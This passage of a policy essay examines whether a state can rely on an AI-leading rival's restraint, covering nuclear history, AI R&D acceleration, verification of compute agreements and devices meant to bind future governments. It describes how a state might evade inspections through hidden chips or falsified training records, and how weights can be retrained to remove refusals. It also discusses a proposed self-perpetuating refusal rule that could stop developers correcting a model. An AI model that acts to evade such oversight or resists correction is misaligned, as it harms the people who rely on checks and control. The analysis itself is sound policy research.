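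Participants' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do for whoever built it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government would have had to cut short its usual procedures to carry out. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Others worried more about the technology's safety, and some of them would have given up part of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

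The disagreement resembles the difference between the two columns of payoffs in the simplified model of the AI race. All the participants received the same scenario, so a president could have heard quite different advice depending on who was in the room. A state's policy towards its rival could therefore change with a few appointments, or with a briefing that convinced existing officials that AGI would be decisive. B would see this as a change in A's intentions even if nobody in A had come to dislike B or want more territory.

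Participants were also unsure about capabilities. They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built what it claimed. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. B would have trouble following the realist advice to base its plans on A's capabilities if A's own government could not tell what its companies had achieved.

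Six sessions cannot show how often real officials would choose either course. RAND did not assign beliefs about AGI at random, so people who already favoured confronting China may have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. The scenario also announced a Chinese crash programme at the start, so participants did not have to guess China's intentions. They were in B's position after the race had begun, when they had no promise to rely on and little reason to ask how long one would last.

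### Players whose aims stay the same

The objection describes a player who turns from restrained to aggressive after sending a signal, but none of these researchers reports an experiment that allowed this. In the games run by Tingley and by Abbink and colleagues, power shifts but both players still want money. In Yoder and Haynes's game, players may be hiding their type, but they keep it for both rounds. The experiments are therefore relevant to the adviser who fears that A is lying and to the one who fears that A will be tempted. The adviser who fears that A's aims will change can learn from them only how people respond to other kinds of risk.

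A small change to Yoder and Haynes's experiment would test the fear that a rival's intentions may change. After the first round, the computer could give every restrained player a 20% chance of receiving aggressive payoffs in the second, and tell both partners the odds. The experiment uses the same 50% threshold for cooperation as Kydd's game, so a player whose partner had convincingly signalled restraint should still cooperate despite a 20% risk of change.

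A second group could face the same 20% risk from a partner who might have been aggressive all along and whose first move revealed nothing. Players who cared only about their expected earnings would treat the two risks alike. If people cooperated less when the risk was that their partner's type would change, they would show more distrust of the future than the odds justified. If they cooperated more, perhaps because they had come to like a partner who had been honest so far, reassurance would work better in practice than the type-shift condition suggests.

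Such an experiment would still make the problem easier than it is for B, because a computer would tell players the odds and B has no such source. The experimenter could withhold the odds and see whether players assumed the worst, as some did at Purdue. The experimenter could also give A's role to a new person halfway through a session and let them decide whether to keep their predecessor's promise. This would be more like an election or a coup than a change of payoffs is, but the new player would have inherited the promise only minutes earlier and would have no supporters demanding that they break it.

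## AI and nuclear weapons compared: speed, warning and recovery

The objection also applied to nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could know what the other's next leader would want, yet they avoided a nuclear war. The objection is more serious for AI only if a change of intentions would do more harm or leave the other side less time to recover. That seems most likely for states without nuclear weapons and for disputes too small to risk a nuclear war over. For the survival of the United States or China, it would be true only if AI could disarm a nuclear power, and the more detailed arguments are against that.

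### How fast the nuclear arsenals grew

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted just over four years, and for most of that time the United States had few bombs. At the end of 1947 it had 13. The American figures below come from totals the government later declassified. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimated the Soviet figures for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
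|---|---:|---:|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1961 | 22,200 | 2,500 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,100 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 |

The American nuclear stockpile doubled about every 20 months between 1949 and 1961, and individual weapons became far more destructive. The hydrogen device the United States tested in November 1952 was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later.

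The Soviet Union took much longer to catch up in numbers. It needed six years to match the American total for 1955 and about 16 years to match the total for 1961. Yet Soviet leaders had less to fear from an American attack in 1977 than in 1955, because extra warheads no longer added much to the damage either side could do. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two former Pentagon analysts, published the Defense Department's calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached their targets, they would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry and kill 30% of the population. With 800, the figures rose only to 77% and 39%.

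### How retaliation reduced the importance of intentions

A large nuclear lead was hard to use even before the Soviet Union had a secure second-strike capability. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces. The United States had about nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Kaysen thought the attack might well succeed. But a few surviving Soviet weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and Kennedy never ordered the attack.

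By the end of the 1960s, Soviet submarines with nuclear missiles were patrolling within range of American cities. From then on, a new leader of either country who wanted to destroy the other country would have faced the destruction of his own. Four men led the Soviet Union in the 28 months between November 1982 and March 1985. Western governments knew little about what some of them wanted, but could still expect each of them to avoid a nuclear war.

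In Patell and Guest's terms, retaliation is a penalty larger than any likely gain from domination. A new government in A could escape most such penalties, for instance by weakening its own courts or taking back a deposit by force, but it cannot remove the threat of retaliation, because B controls the submarines.

The threat of retaliation gave less protection than some accounts suggest. It did not stop the Soviet Union from invading Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 or Afghanistan in 1979. Soviet submarines were also less safe than many people believed. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that American forces became good at tracking them, and that Soviet leaders worried about it. If they are right, the Soviet Union was protected partly by American doubts about whether an attack would find all its nuclear weapons. That protection depends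 on what an attacker believes it can find, and AI might change those beliefs.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has made the closest outside study of how fast a leading developer is progressing. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear answers.

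METR was far from certain of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On the main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

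The cause of the acceleration matters more for B than its exact size. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come simply from Anthropic increasing its computing power faster, and guessed that help from AI explained about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If better AI helps to build better AI, a small lead could grow without further effort to widen it, whereas a stockpile of warheads does not help engineers design better warheads.

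By contrast, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research. AI had taken over some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Forecasters disagree sharply about how soon AI will reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that points to a longer wait. They asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-authored paper that the models had not seen. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved at most 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique gave. METR also found that AI could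 not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though some researchers saw signs that it soon might.

The wide range of these estimates is itself a problem for B. Suppose A would need another six years at the old pace to build a system that B considers dangerous. It would need about 4.6 years at 1.3 times that pace, and two years at 3 times. Even if B knew exactly what A has today, it would not know whether to prepare for such a system in 2028 or in 2031.

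### The American lead

In a September New York Times article, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, Volz and Metz (2026) reported that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, a gap about eight times as long.

It is less clear whether the gap is narrowing. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), from the same month, described China as closing it. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output) could leave Chinese models as much as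 nine months behind.

The gap between A and B can also look different in months than in percentage terms. If A's best model passes 97% of a test and B's passes 94%, B is about 3% behind, but its model fails twice as often. As more models approach full marks, the percentage gap shrinks even if A is extending its lead on harder work that the test leaves out.

A six-month lead may grow. Suppose A and B have been moving at the same pace, and A then doubles its pace while B does not. After one year, B would need 18 months to get to where A is by then, and after two years it would need 30. If B can copy A's methods or steal its models, the lead stays short. Chinese companies have followed American ones closely so far. But IAPS points out that a country with fewer chips may be unable to compete even with the same models, since it can run fewer copies of them. Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable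 American advantage.

IAPS also argues that there is no single point at which one state wins. If the United States built superintelligence a week before China, it would gain little. The advantage depends on how large the gap becomes and how long it lasts. In this respect, AI differs from the later nuclear arms race, when both sides had far more weapons than they could use and neither gained much by being ahead.

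### Benchmark scores and military power

None of these figures measures what a state could do to its rival. METR regards the link between its benchmark results and wider real-world capability as uncertain, and the link to a working weapon is even less direct. If a model designs a better drone, somebody still has to build a factory for it, find the parts and train people to use it. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including Fearon, who expect procurement and production to hold back even brilliant ideas.

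Nuclear weapons moved from testing to proven military use faster than AI has. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test in July 1945, and no government afterwards doubted what the weapon did. Six months of progress in AI may make no difference that military commanders would notice.

Cyberattacks are the main exception. A model that finds flaws in software needs no factory, and its owner can use it on the day training ends. A's lead could therefore give it power over B's networks long before it gave it power over B's submarines. B should pay close attention to a lead of a few months in the border dispute, where A needs only to disrupt those networks for a week, but has less reason to fear conquest from the same lead.

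Rendall and colleagues think the uncertainty about military value is dangerous in its own right. Nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so A and B may disagree about who is stronger, and each might enter a war expecting to win. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's systems before the war. Fearon's bargaining argument assumed that both sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, as American and Soviet leaders could.

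### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The case for a decisive strategic advantage starts with AI that speeds up its own development. IAPS describes how a modest lead could grow quickly once one group had automated its research, because chips and algorithms can both still improve greatly. The leader might turn this into economic and then military superiority, perhaps with weapons nobody has thought of. It might also use the lead to interfere with its rivals' AI programmes. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

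To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would also have to prevent retaliation. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider how AI might help a state do this by finding submarines and mobile launchers, breaking into the systems that transmit launch orders, or improving missile defences. They conclude, as Fearon does, that deterrence would probably survive, because each method faces serious technical obstacles and the defender can adapt.

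Even a nearly perfect attack is not good enough, because some warheads would probably survive. Suppose B has 300 warheads in separate places and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one. A's chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, A would need a success rate above 99.96% against each.

This treats the warheads as independent, which may overstate B's security. If all 300 wait for an order from the same network, A could disable them all by breaking into it once. B can guard against this by giving its forces other ways to act. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed instructions for the captains of their missile submarines in case nobody in London is left to give orders. B could also automate launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and expect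 automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation might protect B against a change in A's intentions, but it could also make an accidental war more likely.

Leaders may also act on a fear that experts consider unfounded. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about this, as do two contributors to the Perry World House volume. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can really do. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear forces. Fearon's technical case therefore helps here only to the extent that leaders believe it.

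On present evidence, Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument about weapons that anyone can describe. Nobody has shown how an AI lead of six months, or even three years, would let a country find all of a rival's nuclear-armed submarines. But the argument applies only to states that have such forces. More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, and many of them have no nuclear-armed ally to protect them. If the United States or China gained a large lead in AI, those countries would depend on its intentions much as Hungary depended on Soviet intentions in 1956.

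Even a state that could dominate its rivals might not find it worthwhile. IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would make victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which would also let the state win and lose almost nothing. With a merely decisive advantage, A would still risk losing a city to a surviving warhead, and it would give up trade and divert resources from its own growth. Those risks and losses might deter a moderately aggressive government. But IAPS doubts that A's earlier promises would add much restraint, since outside pressure would no longer work.

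### Recovering from a surprise

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable. American aircraft detected fallout from the test within days. President Harry Truman approved work on a hydrogen bomb the following January, and by the end of 1952 the United States had more than 800 warheads. The CIA's mistake did little harm because the Soviet Union needed another six years after the test to build an arsenal of about 200 warheads.

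The Soviet Union had been in a worse position in 1945, when it had no bomb, and it recovered too. It had time to do so because the United States never started a preventive war.

B would have less time to respond to AI than to nuclear weapons, because A could go from one system to many more quickly. Once A has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, which may be a great many on the first day if it has spent years building data centres. A might also slow B's recovery without an open war, by quietly corrupting B's training runs or disabling its data centres. B would then have to work out whether its own engineers were making mistakes or A had turned against it.

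Recovering from a rival's lead would be easier in some ways with AI than with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still needed years of work on plutonium and uranium after stealing a bomb design, whereas anyone with the chips to run a stolen model can use it immediately. B could also attack the power stations and cooling systems that A's machines depend on. As in the Cold War, B's best protection is the ability to retaliate, because A's lead need not be fatal while B still has it.

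### A shorter wait and a larger loss

Realists advise B to plan on A's capabilities because intentions can change quickly and capabilities cannot. Fast progress in AI weakens the case for treating capabilities as the safer guide. Around 1960, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have more than 100 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, several times the actual number. They had time to correct the error because missiles take years to build. If A's pace could be anything from 1.3 to 3 times what it used to be, B may not have time to correct a similar error about AI. That risk also makes the realist warning against staking survival on a promise more persuasive.

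Speed also helps B in one respect. If A gains its lead in two years instead of ten, A's government has less time to change before it has that lead. Suppose a restrained A has a 5% chance each year of turning aggressive. The chance that it turns is then about 10% over two years and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) over ten.

Which case B should fear more also depends on how much it would lose in each. In this example, which uses invented units, B loses 5 if A turns aggressive in the slow case, because B sees the danger coming and can still defend itself. B loses 60 in the fast case, because it can't defend itself. B's expected loss is then about 2.0 in the slow case and 5.9 in the fast one. The shorter wait in the fast case makes a betrayal only a quarter as likely, but 12 times as harmful. The table shows how the comparison changes with other values.

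| Assumptions | Expected loss, slow case | Expected loss, fast case |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| A betrayal in the fast case costs 15 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| A betrayal in the slow case costs 20 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| The fast case lasts six months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| In the fast case, A's lead lasts another 20 years | 2.0 | 40.6 |

The fast case stops being worse if B would lose less than about 21 units from a betrayal there, if B would lose more than about 15 units from one in the slow case, or if the wait in the fast case is shorter than about eight months. Changing the yearly risk by the same amount in both cases would not reverse the result, because the risk over ten years can never be more than five times the risk over two. If a race made A's politics more volatile, the fast case would be even worse.

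B's nuclear forces affect the result mainly by changing the size of the loss, set here at 60. If they guarantee that A can never do more than take a strip of border or temporarily disrupt B's economy, the loss may well be below 21, and fast progress then makes A's promise safer to rely on. If A could use AI to disarm B, the loss might be far above 60.

The last row shows the main reason to take little comfort from a shorter wait. A gains its lead after two years, and B then has to rely on A's restraint for as long as the lead lasts. If that is another 20 years, the chance that A turns aggressive at some point rises to about 68%. The American monopoly on the bomb ended after four years, whatever American leaders wanted. A decisive strategic advantage would not run out like that, so B would need to trust every later government of A as well as the first.

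Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that a faster and more transparent AI race could be more stable because it would give states a shared understanding of the risks. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. Brundage objects that the pace itself leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security, with worse consequences as the systems grow more capable.

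Kreps's argument depends on transparency as much as speed, and competition may reduce transparency. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only if Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included, so a rival watching the public models could have missed it. Even people with the internal data disagreed about what it meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In a fast race that B cannot follow, B would have little warning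 and would also face the confusion that Kreps wants to avoid.

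## Technical evidence on verifying and binding AI programmes

B would have less reason to worry about A's future governments if it could see what A was building, and less still if A's machines were physically unable to do B serious harm. A new president can reverse a policy much faster than they can move a data centre.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Other states can find many of the buildings that hold them, because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. Training methods and finished models are harder to track because they are files, which a state can copy or hide quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) sets out what a state would need to know about a rival that had agreed to limit its AI: where the chips are, how the rival uses them and what the resulting models can do. Satellites help mainly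 with locating the chips. Power readings may show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, but not what the model is for.

### Checking what A declares

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the task in two. A would declare its large data centres and what it runs on them, and B would check that the declarations are true and complete. They describe six largely independent ways to check. Security features inside the chips could keep signed records of what they run, devices on the cables could sample the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. B could also use whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying.

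Inspectors could also rerun parts of A's training. A would hand over its code, data and copies of the model saved along the way, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same results. If A had falsified the records for 5% of the stretches and the inspectors repeated 50, they would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of those. But A might invent records that pass the test, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this.

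A would be reluctant to show B its most valuable models, for the same reason that states fear arms inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. A's own machines would first compute short codes from the data they had used, without revealing the data. A would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where the codes would prove that A had not swapped it. Programs that both states had agreed on would then test the data and release only the result.

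### What exists and what does not

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement governments could already verify, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
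| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on A's most powerful models would restrict what data centres compute. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions concerns weapons, where even five years of work would not help much with verification, because weapons move around and armed forces do not want rivals examining their software.

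Some of the tools needed to verify AI programmes already exist. Nvidia and other companies make chips that can test private data without exposing it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to evaluate models confidentially. It is much less certain that these features would stop a government that owned the chips from cheating. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 new weaknesses in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

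Separate monitoring devices would be easier to add to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because precise checks might require one device for each of millions of chips and some methods for interpreting the readings do not exist yet.

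Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, since they need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, and a company with that many people involved would have struggled to keep a violation secret. As AI takes over more of the research, A will need fewer people to break an agreement, so fewer will be able to report it.

### Looking for a programme that may not exist

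A developer testing its own system can examine whatever it likes. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, points out that an outside verifier lacks this control because the other side operates the system and only signals that it is complying. The verifier's position is worst when the other side has not admitted that a system exists.

A can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, as states have done by testing nuclear weapons, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Even if A opened every data centre that B knows about, B could still suspect that another was hidden under a mountain. Harack and colleagues see a partial solution in counting chips. If B knows how many chips A has, each one that inspectors find doing permitted work is one fewer that could be in a secret project.

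Suppose A has bought a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 97% of them. The other 30,000 might be broken or hidden. A project that needs 100,000 chips for three months would take ten months with 30,000. If better methods later halve the computing it needs, it would take five months, even if A hides no more chips. Baker and colleagues expect such advances to make violations easier, so they do not think checks can prevent them indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

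If A had a secret chip factory, the count would be wrong from the start. A could also split its training among many small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical. If A cheats, it will choose the route B watches least well. So if B has a 99% chance of catching false records at declared sites but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden site, its chance of catching A is roughly 40%.

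Even so, records that inspectors collect under a restrained government remain useful after it falls. New leaders who wanted a secret project would have to divert chips that B was already tracking or make more, and B would have a chance to notice either step.

### Acting on uncertain signs

Under mutual assured AI malfunction, B would have to recognise A's bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that B could easily misjudge this. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms and designs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with far less infrastructure than American companies used for theirs, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

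B might see A stockpiling chips and respond by sabotaging what was only a national cloud-computing service. It might also miss a new design and do nothing until A had superintelligence. A breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it, and they would have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a laboratory can steal from it.

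Some invented numbers show how often B might attack by mistake. Suppose A makes a bid for dominance in 5% of years. B's analysts detect 90% of these bids, but in 10% of the other years they mistake ordinary work for one. Over a thousand years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If B attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary work.

An agreement with inspectors would give B options between ignoring an alarm and bombing a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could ask for an explanation, demand a closer inspection, request a temporary pause and then impose partial penalties. These steps would identify many false alarms, provided A could not finish its project while the two sides were still talking.

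Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubts that intelligence would be reliable enough to justify a war. He adds that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal promises not to attack each other's AI progress and restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also watch China's programme closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would harden its networks and infrastructure so that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

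Mazarr accepts that the promises would not be enough on their own, because the United States and China trust each other too little. A later government could also break them. Resilience is a better answer to the objection because a hardened power grid protects B whatever A comes to want. But Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for inspectors to rule out secret data centres. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might get round this by checking and sealing data centres built in shipping containers, which A would then move to undisclosed locations, but the idea still needs research.

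The proposal also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side suddenly gains an absolute advantage. Mazarr concedes that a single decisive threshold would change his assessment. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated is some evidence against a gradual transition, though faster progress on benchmarks does not necessarily cause a sudden change in military power.

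### Devices meant to outlast a government

Patell and Guest describe several ways the United States might make its restraint harder to abandon. They consider the most ambitious ones speculative and very unlikely to win American support today.

One proposal is to keep a large share of American chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because their owners could keep using them, whereas a deposit of money has to be returned at some point, after which the depositor is free to attack.

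A new American government would inherit this arrangement. To attack without losing the chips, it would have to capture them at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. It could instead make them matter less by building more chips at home. Suppose half of A's chips are abroad, and the number at home doubles every year while the number abroad stays the same. After three years, A would risk only a ninth of its chips by attacking. An agreement could require A to keep half of its chips abroad, but B would then have to count the chips at home, which is difficult because A could hide some. The government of the country hosting the chips might also change.

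A cheaper measure would be to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Developers would then train their models to refuse to help with an attack. This would be the easiest measure for a new government to reverse, because anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Public procedures for changing the specification might give B some warning, but only if the government followed them.

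A model that refuses to attack might still help build a successor that does not refuse. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each model must refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and dangerous because developers might lose the ability to correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong.

Limits built into chips could be harder to remove. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would stop developers from creating models with particular threatening capabilities, although the technology may need "several years" of development. Baker and colleagues describe a related design in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive approval from a verifier. If the chips were tamper-proof, a new government that broke the agreement would soon lose most of the chips' computing power. But A would have to give another party the power to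 disable its computers, and that party's intentions could also change.

A government could escape such limits by making new chips without them, which would take time and might be visible. It might also achieve its aims with the restricted chips. For example, a model that cannot design weapons could still make discoveries in physics or materials science that the government's engineers could use to build them.

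Patell and Guest also consider weapons that cannot strike first because they fire only after detecting an attack, which Eric Drexler proposed in 1987 as "active shields". Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but these restrain individual officers, not the government. A government that wanted to strike first could feed active shields false evidence of an attack, or build ordinary weapons alongside them. B would therefore need to know that the shields made up most of A's arsenal and that A was not secretly replacing them.

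A system with a simpler rule would be harder to fool. For example, a missile could disable itself whenever it entered B's airspace, which would only require it to track its location. But A could not then use the missile to retaliate against B, so A would give up part of its deterrent.

Laws can slow a new government down without new technology, if legislators draft them with AI in mind. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required this for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack on a rival's networks might fall outside such a law, because it could involve no troops and be over in a day.

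The foreign chips and the hardware limits are the most robust to a change of government, because the new leaders would have to do something physical before they were free to act. The specification is the least robust, since they could retrain the model in secret.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as the shared measure a week before the statement.

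Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting the computing power used in training, because it would register at least some of the gains from more efficient training. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report models above that level, so a limit there would have missed most of those Claude models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz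 calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

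| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 is much more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but still scores below both o1 and o3. A developer could also shift its loss figure by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

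These weaknesses would matter more between A and B than between companies. Each laboratory now measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not figures. A neutral data centre could test both states' models on the same secret text, but B would still not know whether A had submitted its best model. Pachocki proposes limits that each company adopts for itself, so a company could also drop them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

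### How much time limits could buy

A limit can delay the day when A could do B serious harm. It can also lengthen A's breakout time, which begins only when A abandons the limit. A cap on perplexity would delay that day more than it would lengthen the breakout time.

Ivanov found, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, that among public models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best public models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of A's models, and A was two years from a system that B considered dangerous, a cap would extend this to about 3.8 years, with a range of 2.7 to 5.7 years across that interval. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into other methods. If A's next government dropped the cap, A might need only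 the months that a new training run takes.

Taking chips out of A's reach would lengthen its breakout time more directly. If A lost a million chips that it kept abroad, it would have to replace them or train more slowly. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million of its leading H100 chips in 2024. At that rate, replacing a million chips would take six to eight months even if A got every chip Nvidia shipped. Production has grown since, so the delay would now be shorter. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could limit chip manufacturing if they needed more time to prepare defences, though this would be costly.

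The breakout time also determines how often inspectors must check. If A needs six months to build a dangerous system and B needs four to respond, B must discover a breach within two months. Annual visits would be too infrequent, but sensors that report daily might be enough. The estimate that such sensors take several months to install matters because B needs them in place before A's government changes.

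None of this gives B time to respond to a model that A has already trained. If the model can find flaws in the software that runs B's power grid, A's next government could use it against B on its first day in office. Harack and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on agreements about which models states may create than on how they may use them.
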